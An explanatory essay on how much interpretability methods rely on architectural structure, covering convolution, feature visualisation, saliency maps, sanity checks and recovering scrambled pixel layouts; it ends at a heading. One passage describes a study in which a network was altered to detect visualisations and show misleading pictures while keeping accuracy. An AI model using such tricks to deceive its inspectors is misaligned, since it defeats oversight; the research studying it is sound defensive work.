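# Does interpretability depend on structure built into a model's architecture?

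## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained AI model, rather than observing its inputs and outputs. Nearly all the models studied are neural networks. Each has an architecture, which is a design fixed before training that determines which parts connect to which and what arithmetic they do. Researchers often rely on that design when they look inside a model. The open question is how much they rely on it, and whether more general models, with less structure built in, would be harder to inspect.

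Suppose a network reads handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. One of its units multiplies each pixel's brightness by a number specific to that pixel and adds up the 784 products. If we place those numbers at their pixels' positions on a 28-by-28 grid and shade each square accordingly, we may see, for example, a bright bar next to a dark one and guess that the unit responds to an edge. If we then shuffle the pixels, using the same random order for every image, and shuffle the numbers to match, the drawing looks like static. The network still computes what it did before, because each number still multiplies the brightness of its own pixel and the order of the terms doesn't change their sum.

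The viewer knew from the image format which pixels were next to each other. The shuffle removed that knowledge but took nothing away from the network.

### What a network consists of

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes a neural network as a chain of many simple mathematical operations, with a large set of numbers, called parameters, that describe its internal connections. Most parameters are weights, which are multipliers like the 784 above. Activations are the numbers that the units produce in response to a particular input, so they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A layer is a group of units that work at the same stage. Developers choose an architecture, some data and a training method, but they don't write the weights by hand; training adjusts them until the outputs improve. For this reason, Dario Amodei,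 a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a remark he credits to a colleague.

The unit in the digit example belonged to a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer. Many image networks instead use convolution, in which a small grid of weights, perhaps five by five, slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at each place. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) identifies the two assumptions that convolution adds: locality, meaning that nearby pixels belong together, and translation invariance, meaning that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting anywhere in it. It rates the assumptions in a fully connected layer as very weak. An assumption built into the design before training is an architectural prior. The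 usual term in the literature is "inductive bias", which can be broader. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) applies it to any assumption that guides learning, including those from the data representation, the error metric or the training algorithm.

Layout means which inputs or units are near which others (technical papers call it topology). A permutation is a fixed reordering that leaves each input or unit intact, like the shuffle above. Convolution uses the layout, but a fully connected layer does not. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved that, with the usual training methods and random starting weights, permuting the inputs the same way in training and testing does not change a trained fully connected network's predictions, on average over those starting weights.

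*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) supports this with an experiment comparing the two designs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, before and after one fixed shuffle of the pixels. The fully connected network performed almost identically on both versions. The convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on the ordinary digits, but on the shuffled ones it learned more slowly and performed worse than the fully connected network throughout.

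The prior changes how much data training needs. In principle, a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network by setting the unneeded connections to zero and repeating weights where necessary, as Li and colleagues point out. But they constructed a task on which a convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples regardless of input size, while a fully connected one, under most standard gradient methods, needs a number that grows with the square of the input's size.

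### Three kinds of built-in structure

The pixel grid is structure in the arrangement of the inputs, and so is the sequence of a text. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that cuts text into tokens (usually pieces of words; for images, patches) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Numbers called position encodings mark each token's place in the sequence. Tokens exchange information through attention. At each position, the model computes a weight for every position it can draw on and takes in information from each in proportion to its weight. For a text of a hundred tokens, these weights fill a hundred-by-hundred table. Because the tokens come in a known order, a researcher can easily print this table with the words along both edges. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) reports that some attention heads, the parallel units that each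 compute such a table, follow particular syntactic relations. It also warns that the weights do not always correspond to what matters for the model's behaviour.

Structure also lies in the way the parts of a network communicate. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out. In simplified notation, the stream after *n* layers is

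hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, each *a* is what one layer's attention adds, and each *m* is what that layer's MLP adds. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small fully connected network that works on each position separately, with the same weights at every position. Because the terms add up, a researcher can ask how much each one contributed.

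Much of the reading from the stream is also simple. A linear readout extracts information from activations by matrix multiplication alone, and the model uses one to turn the final vector into a prediction of the next token. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this explains why some very simple inspection tools succeed. They reason that if later steps extract a property by matrix multiplication, the property has to lie along the same directions in every text where it occurs.

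Researchers use those tools to look for features, properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this passage is in French". A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read one such property from the activations, so it finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature. They test cause and effect with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to see what changes. All these methods help researchers search for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a set of features and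 the weighted connections between them.

Researchers look for directions, even though single units would be simpler, partly because of the basis, the set of axes used to write down a vector of activations. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the units are natural things to examine. In the residual stream, Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out an axis. One could rotate the whole basis and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation, so there is no particular reason to expect individual numbers in the stream to mean anything.

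The remaining kind of structure is the form of the intermediate steps. Many language models write out their reasoning as text before they answer. Anyone can read that text, though it may not faithfully reflect the computation. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps stay in hidden vectors, so there is no text to read. Diffusion language models are a related case because they fill in tokens at many positions at once over repeated rounds. Barez and colleagues note that methods that use the next predicted token as the sign of the model's behaviour therefore do not apply directly.

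### The argument in premises

The worry about more general models rests on three premises:

1. Current methods use structure that the architecture supplies.
2. More general future models will supply less of it.
3. An inspector cannot cheaply recover what is missing.

If all of them hold, such models will be harder to inspect, at least until someone invents better methods.

Researchers who survey the field accept the first premise in some form. Barez and colleagues say that the transformer's modular structure and additive flow of information make it "particularly amenable to mechanistic analysis". They also describe a difficulty with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small sub-networks. Patching an activation can change the later routing, which makes it hard to tell what produced the effect. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*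 (2026) goes further, arguing that localisation tends to make a model more interpretable and that ordinary electronic hardware, with its fast long-distance connections, encourages less localised models. Its proposed remedies include chemical and molecular-mechanical computers. The paper bases its case on a comparison between two interpretable classes of model and deep networks, but these classes differ from deep networks in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locality.

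The first premise also calls for some caution. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that an architecture's built-in parts are poor units of explanation. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers are too coarse. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly for this reason, but these are also far from perfect. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-direction autoencoder's reconstructions, the model did only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. Inspection therefore starts with the built-in parts, but it is incomplete even when all of them are present.

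The second premise is a forecast. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of this research has covered just three model families (convolutional image models, BERT-type transformers and GPT-type transformers) and that future frontier models may use other architectures. Those architectures would not necessarily be less structured, though, so a forecast that they will be adds a further claim.

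Some people doubt that structure matters much. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the hard-to-interpret part of a network comes from the domain it trains on. A model of all human text would then be complicated in any architecture, and removing a grid or some position numbers would add little complexity. In the comments, one reader agreed that much easier alternatives probably don't exist, but objected that networks are also hard to read for reasons that don't come from the domain. One is superposition, where a network packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions. The same reader admitted to having no rigorous argument. Another reader called transformers "too general purpose for their own good", because many functions end up jumbled together in the same operations. Nobody in the exchange measured anything, and settling the question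 would take cases where the task stays the same and the structure changes.

### Imposed, learned and readable structure

The premises also omit a step, because a trained model may have a structure that its architecture does not impose. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) describes fully connected networks, whose design did not favour neighbouring inputs. Their units still came to concentrate their weights on small patches of the input. Together the patches tiled the whole input, and the units resembled the filters of a convolutional network.

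*Scaling MLPs* (2023) found the same tendency in larger fully connected image networks, whose first-layer weights became more localised as the training set grew. Without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the weights stayed largely unstructured even when images were abundant. The usual alterations are crops and mirror images, which require knowing how the pixels are arranged in a grid, so augmentation may have reintroduced some information about that layout through the training data.

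A person cannot read a model just because it has learned a layout. *Scaling MLPs* draws the weights by reshaping each unit's list of numbers into the width and height of the image, which requires knowing the pixel order. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* sorts the hidden units by the position of their patches before plotting some of them. Someone with the same weights but not the pixel order would see only static, as in the digit example, even though the network would work just as well.

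*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) reports that shuffling the pixels in photographs preserves their information but hides the structure from human viewers and stops networks with local connections, such as convolutional networks, from learning it. The structure may still be recoverable, since correlations between pixels can reveal which ones were neighbours.

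The hidden units in a layer have no inherent order. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives a short proof. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer *i* and Pᵢ any permutation of that layer's units. Replacing every Wᵢ with PᵢᵀWᵢPᵢ₋₁, while keeping the network's inputs and final outputs in their original order, leaves the output exactly the same, because each layer's new weights undo the reordering of the layer before.

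In a convolutional network, a single array of weights has both ordered and unordered dimensions. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two layers as having four indices: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel, where a channel is one filter's set of outputs. Fixing both channels leaves a small grid that is easy to draw. The channels have no natural order, so the researchers worked out what they represent by other means, often by generating an image that shows what a unit responds to.

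The cases bear on different premises. Convolutional image networks, where the grid matters most, test whether current methods use what the architecture supplies. Linear readouts test the same thing for internal communication, and other sequence architectures test whether the tools still work when the design changes. Scrambled images and robots with unlabelled sensors test whether recovering a missing layout takes a lot of effort. Vision models without a grid and language models without position encodings test whether a trained model ends up with a layout that nobody gave it, and whether a person can then find it. Hidden units show how much inspection can reveal where there was no layout to begin with. Models that reason in hidden vectors test both reliance on supplied structure and recovery of missing structure, since the written steps disappear and an inspector has to find a substitute.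 No experiment on present models can settle whether future ones will supply less structure.

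## Convolutional image networks

Researchers used convolutional image classifiers to develop many of the best-known methods for looking inside neural networks, mostly between 2009 and 2021. Most of these methods use the pixel grid, though some use it only to display the result.

### A filter and its picture

Take a filter with a 3-by-3 grid of weights that responds to vertical edges, and a patch of an image that gets brighter from left to right:

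```
weights          patch
-1   0   1       2   5   9
-1   0   1       1   5   8
-1   0   1       2   6   9
```

The weighted sum is (9 + 8 + 9) − (2 + 1 + 2) = 21. The weights, drawn as shaded squares, form a dark column on the left and a bright one on the right.

Now number the cells 1 to 9, row by row, and rearrange both grids into the order 6, 2, 1, 7, 3, 8, 5, 9, 4:

```
weights          patch
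 1   0  -1       8   5   2
-1   1   0       2   9   6
 0   1  -1       5   9   1
```

The sum is 8 − 2 − 2 + 9 + 9 − 1, which is still 21. But the new drawing no longer has the columns, and nobody would guess from it that the filter finds edges.

In a whole network, the shuffle moves pixels across the entire image. A sliding filter then stops working, because the nine pixels it needs lie scattered, in a different pattern for each place. To keep the computation we have to write the layer out as a fully connected one. On a 28-by-28 image the filter fits in 26 × 26 = 676 places, so the layer becomes a table W with 676 rows and 784 columns. Each row holds the nine weights in the columns of the pixels they multiply, and zeros everywhere else. If P is the permutation and x the image, then

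(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx

because Pᵀ undoes P. All 676 outputs stay the same, but the nine weights no longer sit together in a small square. The layout does leave traces in the table. If none of the filter's weights is zero, two places that used to be side by side still share six of their nine pixels, so a patient person could work out from the weights which places were neighbours.

In real networks, only the first layer's weights are easy to draw, because its inputs are the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Deeper layers can have hundreds of input channels. *Visualizing Weights* compresses these channels into three factors, shows the factors as red, green and blue, and leaves the two spatial dimensions unchanged. The drawings show clear spatial structure, and some of it is due to the architecture. In networks that average over all positions after their last convolutional layer, the weights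 of the last few layers appear as horizontal bands.

### Generating an image that excites a unit

To find out what a channel represents, researchers often use feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it so that a chosen unit responds more strongly. If f(x) is the unit's activation on image x, each step is

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula mentions neighbours, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that it applies to any network whose gradients we can compute.

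Unfortunately the formula alone doesn't give usable pictures. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, the result is an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly and means nothing to a person. Part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or merge nearby ones, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore add constraints, and this is where the grid comes in. One constraint penalises total variation, the difference between neighbouring pixels:

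TV(x) = Σ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

Other methods blur the image at every step, or shift, rotate and rescale it slightly so that only patterns that survive these movements remain. Another method adjusts the image as a sum of waves rather than pixel by pixel. This works well because the correlation between a pixel and its left neighbour is about the same all over a photograph. If the pixels were shuffled and we didn't know their original order, we could still run the basic step, but we could not apply any of these corrections.

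The most realistic pictures come from methods that avoid hand-made smoothness rules, such as searching only among images that a second, trained network can generate. But *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the second network.

Recent work uses newer methods to find features but still visualises them this way. *SALVE* (2025) uses a total variation penalty and random image transformations to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does the same for concept directions, with rotation, scaling and cropping.

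A network can be altered so that its visualisations are misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The circuit checks whether the input is a natural image or a synthetic visualisation and passes on a different unit's activation in each case. This let them make the last layer's visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy.

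Those networks had been tampered with, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process visualisations and natural images largely along different paths. They proved that the visualisation method is reliable only for a very small set of functions, about which the inspector must already know a lot, and they suggest building networks with more enforced structure. Their work supports the idea that structure helps inspection, but it also shows that a grid is not enough structure, since the networks they tampered with were convolutional.

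### Heatmaps over the image

Feature visualisation describes a unit in general. A saliency map concerns one image, and shades each part of it according to how much it mattered for the output. The earliest version of class activation mapping (CAM) works only on networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces K channels, each a small grid of activations Aᵏ. The network averages each channel over its Z positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages as the score for a class:

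S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ )

The method consists only of swapping the two sums. The bracket on the right is the contribution of position (i, j), and plotting it for every position gives the heatmap. A network with a different ending needs rebuilding and retraining before the method can be used. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this raised the error rate of one standard network, VGG-16, from 30.4% to 33.4%.

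Their own method, Grad-CAM, leaves the network as it is and gets the channel weights from gradients. With y as the class score,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The first line measures how strongly the score depends on channel k, averaged over all positions. The second uses those averages as weights to sum the channels at each position, then sets negative totals to zero. For VGG-16 the result is a 14-by-14 map, which the method stretches to the size of the image. The method located objects about as well as CAM did, without CAM's loss of accuracy.

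The formula requires a layer that computes the same channels at many positions, but it doesn't depend on how those positions are arranged. If we shuffle the 196 positions in the same way for every channel, each αₖ stays the same, because an average doesn't depend on order, and the values of L move with their positions. The arrangement matters when we lay the map over the picture. The formula can't produce a map from a fully connected layer, because each unit there has one value for the whole image, so L would be a single number. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore chose the last convolutional layer, which is the deepest layer that still has spatial information.

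The grid makes these maps easy to draw, but they are also easy to misread. Stretching the map also assumes that each cell reflects the pixels underneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, checked this by altering an image step by step until the activation in one cell of a 7-by-7 map vanished, and looking at which pixels had changed. In a shallower face-recognition network, these were roughly the pixels beneath the cell. In deeper networks, cells at the top of the map depended on pixels in the middle of the face. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most CAM methods still gave positive scores there.

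Grad-CAM is still widely used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes it as common in research on tissue images, for example to locate metastases. Newer variants mostly change how they weight the channels. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) argues that a single weight per channel discards where in the channel the relevance lies. Its method keeps a separate weight for each position, so it depends more on the grid than Grad-CAM does. Grad-CAM can perform poorly in practice. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), its maps for two convolutional networks stayed in much the same quadrant of the image regardless of the defect.

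### Curve detectors

The most detailed use of the grid is a study of units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these units in one early layer, each with its own preferred orientation. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve in one unit's preferred orientation. His labels matched the unit's activations well, with strong activations corresponding to clear curves. The group also drew artificial curves, some of which activated units up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. When they rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding as the next became active.

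Someone with a network that takes shuffled pixels could repeat most of this by passing photographs and drawn curves through the same shuffle and recording which ones made the unit fire. They would need a device that does the shuffling, but they wouldn't need to know the order it uses.

Reading a mechanism from the weights, by contrast, can depend on their spatial arrangement. *Zoom In* shows the 5-by-5 grid of weights that links an early, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit responds when the earlier detector has found a matching piece of curve at each point. Weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve, and the whole pattern rotates with the later unit's orientation. (The grid is a slight simplification, since it is the product of two layers' weights and ignores a nonlinear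 step between them.) In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand according to this account, and its units responded to curves much as the learned ones did. This is strong evidence that they had understood the mechanism, which they found by looking at pictures of the weights. They could not have seen that the positive weights lay along a curve if the 25 positions had been in random order.

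Other built-in structure also had an effect. InceptionV1 splits some layers into parallel branches, and Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* reports that all the curve-related units of the layer in question ended up in the branch with 5-by-5 filters. *Zoom In* found curve detectors in four families of image networks, all of them convolutional, so this finding doesn't show whether curve detectors would form without convolution.

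The first survey of curve detectors found no single unit that covered certain orientations well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) filled some of these gaps by running a sparse autoencoder on the network's early layers. The autoencoder finds directions without visualizing the weights, so in this case a method that makes little use of the network's layout found detectors that people studying single units had missed.

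### Structure that is there before training

An architecture that makes a network easier to visualize may also produce convincing visualizations of an untrained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. At each stage they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. A method that explains what the network has learned should give very different maps once all the weights are random.

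Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' layer-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no change however many layers they randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible through several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with randomly shuffled labels, which taught the networks nothing true about digits, until they had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

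They traced the effect to convolution with a very small example. Take one random 3-by-3 filter w, set its negative outputs to zero, and add up the rest over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel is then

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and each *a* is 1 if the filter's output at that nearby position is positive and 0 if not. In a uniform area the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge shows up in the map. An untrained filter thus produces an outline drawing of whatever is in the photograph. The same gradient for a random linear model with no convolution is white noise. The recognisable picture comes from the input and the architecture together.

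Later work has found limits to the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the image contains several objects but only one determines the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that some similarity scores stay high because structure from the input survives the randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless.

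They have nevertheless become routine, and they still catch things. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the weight test on a classifier of crop diseases with 40 images. Its figures are rank correlations with the original map, where 1 means the same ordering of pixels and 0 means no relation:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
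| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. It did well on Adebayo and colleagues' label test, but when the network's weights were randomised, its maps hardly changed until the randomisation reached earlier layers. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), a map for a steering network still had a correlation of 0.56 with the original after every weight was randomised.

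Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, looked at the same built-in structure from the other side and put it to use. They took an untrained convolutional network with about two million parameters, fed it fixed random noise z, and adjusted its weights θ until its output matched a single target image x₀:

minimise ‖f(z; θ) − x₀‖²

"Deep Image Prior" compared how quickly a convolutional network fits four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network fitted the first two much faster than the last two. The shuffled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so only their arrangement can explain the slower fit. Nothing in a fully connected network's architecture would make it fit one arrangement faster than the other.

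This makes an untrained network useful for cleaning up pictures. If the fitting stops early enough, the output contains the image and little of the noise. On a standard set of nine noisy colour images, Ulyanov and colleagues reached 31.0 decibels of signal relative to error (higher is better) by averaging the outputs over steps and two runs. Two popular methods that also need no training scored 31.4 and 30.3. On one test set of small images enlarged fourfold, the untrained network scored 29.9, against 28.4 for ordinary interpolation and 32.1 for a trained network. So a good part, but not all, of what looks like knowledge of images is present before any learning. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) reports later uses of untrained networks, including faster magnetic resonance imaging.

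Deep Image Prior also used the untrained network to inspect what a layer has kept of an image. One way to do this is to search for other images that give the same activations. The search usually needs a total variation penalty, for the same reason as feature visualisation does. When an untrained convolutional network generated the images instead, the results looked much more natural. Some of that natural look must come from the generator, so a clear picture is weak evidence that the inspected layer contains one.

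### Findings that do not need the grid

One could reply, with some justification, that the most interesting findings about image networks concern abstract concepts, for which a pixel's position hardly matters. A linear probe for "contains a car" doesn't need the layout, just as the edge filter's sum didn't. *Probing the Probes* finds directions for concepts such as cars, cats and pool tables, and uses the layout mainly to visualize them.

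*Zoom In* describes a harder case, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. Looking at the photographs that activate the unit is almost enough to show what it detects, but not how the network computes it. Over several layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to both. The evidence for this comes partly from the spatial positions of the weights, which make units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have relied on eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The positions of the weights would then have been much less useful for understanding the network.

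## Recovering the layout of scrambled images

Someone who has a network's weights but not its pixel order may still be able to work out the order. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. If every image is shuffled in the same way, pixels that used to be neighbours still get brighter and darker together. In *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007) used this similarity to put about a thousand pixels roughly back in place from about a thousand images.

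### From correlations to a map

The data form a table with one row per image and one column per pixel, and the columns are in an arbitrary order. For every pair of columns i and j, the method computes the correlation ρᵢⱼ. This is 1 if the two pixels' brightnesses rise and fall exactly together, −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The method ignores the sign, because pixels on opposite sides of an edge can vary in opposite directions, so a strong negative correlation also suggests that two pixels are close. It then computes a pseudo-distance:

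Dᵢⱼ = √(−log |ρᵢⱼ|)

A perfect correlation gives a pseudo-distance of 0, and weaker correlations give larger values. Le Roux and colleagues got the formula by assuming that correlation falls with distance along a bell curve and solving for the distance. (They dropped a constant factor, which only changes the scale of the map.)

Real correlations need not follow a bell curve. Suppose that four pixels lie in a row and that the correlation between any two is 0.6 to the power of their separation. Using natural logarithms, the distances from the first pixel are:

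| Separation | Correlation | Pseudo-distance | Length of the path through the pixels between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.011 | 1.429 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 1.238 | 2.144 |

The pseudo-distances should be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, but they grow only with the square root of the separation. They don't fit a straight line, since the first and third pixels are 1.011 apart while the two steps between them add up to 1.429. They fit a path along the edges of a cube that turns a right angle at every pixel. A longer row would need another dimension for each extra pixel, so a method that treated these numbers as true distances would turn a straight row into a very crumpled shape.

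The distances between immediate neighbours are all equal, as they should be, so the method relies only on short distances. It links each pixel to the k pixels with the smallest pseudo-distances and measures every longer distance along the shortest path through the links. If each of our four pixels is linked only to its immediate neighbours, the path lengths, shown in the last column, are in the right ratio.

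If k is too large, the error returns. For example, if the first pixel also had a link to the third, that link, of length 1.011, would be the shortest path between them. With too few links, the graph can split into pieces with no path between them, as often happened for k below 4. Le Roux and colleagues used k = 4, which is also the number of immediate neighbours a pixel has inside a square grid.

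The remaining step finds coordinates that match the path lengths. From here on, D stands for the path length:

Mᵢⱼ = −½ (Dᵢⱼ² − rᵢ − rⱼ + m)

where rᵢ is the average of D² over row i of the distance table and m is the average over the whole table. If the distances come from points in ordinary space, M contains the dot products of their positions, measured from the centre of the points. The main eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, then give the coordinates. For the four pixels, with one step as the unit, the result is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a second dimension would add nothing. The result could equally be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the row may come out reversed. For an image, the method keeps two eigenvectors.

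This last step is called multidimensional scaling, and an existing algorithm, Isomap, combines it with shortest paths. Le Roux and colleagues' contribution was to apply Isomap to pixels, whereas such algorithms usually arrange whole images or other data points.

The recovered positions don't fall exactly on a grid. To get an ordinary image back, Le Roux and colleagues rotate the map and fill each grid cell with a weighted average of nearby pixels, giving the closest ones by far the most weight. The result can be used in any program that takes images as input, including a convolutional network.

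### Photographs, digits and sound

The main test used NORB, a collection of object photographs, in a version with cluttered backgrounds. Le Roux and colleagues shrank the photographs to 27 by 27 pixels, or 729 in all. Before measuring the error, they rotated, mirrored and rescaled each map to fit the true grid as closely as possible. The error is the root mean square distance between a pixel's recovered and true positions:

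| Images | Error, in pixels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.25 |
| 50 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 |

Ten images are nearly useless, as the resulting map is little better than putting every pixel at the centre of the grid, which would give an error of about 11 pixels. A hundred images are enough for a reasonable map. After that, the error falls slowly, and doubling the number of images from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces it by only 0.08 of a pixel.

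On 250 of these photographs, they compared four ways of turning distances into a map. Isomap was the most robust and multidimensional scaling applied directly to the pseudo-distances was the worst, for the same reason as in the worked example. Plotted against true distance, the pseudo-distances followed a straight line only over a small neighbourhood, whereas Isomap's path lengths stayed close to a straight line across the image.

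MNIST digits were harder because their border pixels are nearly always blank. The method treats pixels that hardly vary as similar, even when they are on opposite sides of the image, and pulling them together tends to fold the map over on itself. Le Roux and colleagues removed every pixel whose standard deviation was below 15% of the largest one, which left about 400 of the 784. The removed pixels got no position, which does little harm if they are always background. In another version of the paper, they compared the methods on 750 digits, against 250 photographs, and attributed the difference to the border pixels.

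They also tested the method on sound, using 2,600 spectrograms made from 100 blues recordings. Each spectrogram showed the strength of 30 frequency bands at 30 successive moments spanning about a third of a second. They treated the 900 values as pixels in an unknown order and removed the 30 that varied least. They report that the method worked well again, but give no error figure. "Near" here means close in time and pitch, so the method doesn't require a spatial layout.

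### Why so few images are enough

An earlier argument suggested that this should be very hard. Yann LeCun and John Denker conjectured in 1992 that the two-dimensional structure of images would take a huge number of bits to specify for a learner that started out treating all pixel orders as equally likely. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, retell their example, which concerns the optic nerve. If all ways of connecting its millions of fibres to the brain were equally probable, they write, the genome would not have enough bits to encode the right one, and no lifetime would be long enough to learn it. (Yoshua Bengio is a co-author both of this chapter and of the paper that disputes the conjecture.)

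Le Roux and colleagues answer by counting. The number of possible orders of d pixels is N = d!, which is enormous, but what matters for learning is its logarithm:

log N ≈ d log d − d

The d = 400 usable pixels of MNIST can be arranged in N = d! orders, and log N is about 2,000. Suppose we score each order by how well it fits n images and pick the best. A standard result in learning theory limits how far an order's score on those images can be from its score on images in general, and this limit is proportional to √(log N / n). Since log N is at most d log d, a small multiple of d log d images, some thousands, should be enough to choose a good order.

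In practice they needed fewer, and they give two reasons. First, many orders work equally well, since it doesn't matter if the picture is rotated or mirrored or has a few pixels slightly out of place. Second, the data supply much more than one score for each order. With 400 pixels there are 79,800 pairs, and the correlation for each pair gives information about where those two pixels belong. The counting argument doesn't explain how to find the best order when there are far too many to try one by one. Isomap solves this problem by using the pairwise scores instead of searching through the orders.

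The genome part of the optic nerve argument looks doubtful too. By the same formula, specifying one particular wiring of a million fibres takes about 18 million bits. The human genome can hold roughly six billion, though how much of that could encode wiring is a separate question.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bengio and LeCun conclude that wirings cannot all be equally likely, and that a good wiring is simple to describe because it keeps neighbours together. Le Roux and colleagues concede that they did not treat all orders as equally likely either, because their method is biased towards orders in which nearby pixels behave alike. Their experiment shows that this one general bias, plus a modest number of images, can replace detailed knowledge of the grid.

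Kotani and Ng (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, trained a model of the visual cortex using only the optic nerve signals from a simulated retina. By learning to predict how those signals would change during small eye movements, the model inferred each light-sensitive cell's position, colour type and inhibitory connections to its neighbours. This was easier than recovering a fully shuffled image because the simulated nerve distorts the image but keeps its spatial arrangement. The model also stores a two-dimensional position for each cell from the start, so it didn't have to discover the number of dimensions.

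### Finding the number of dimensions

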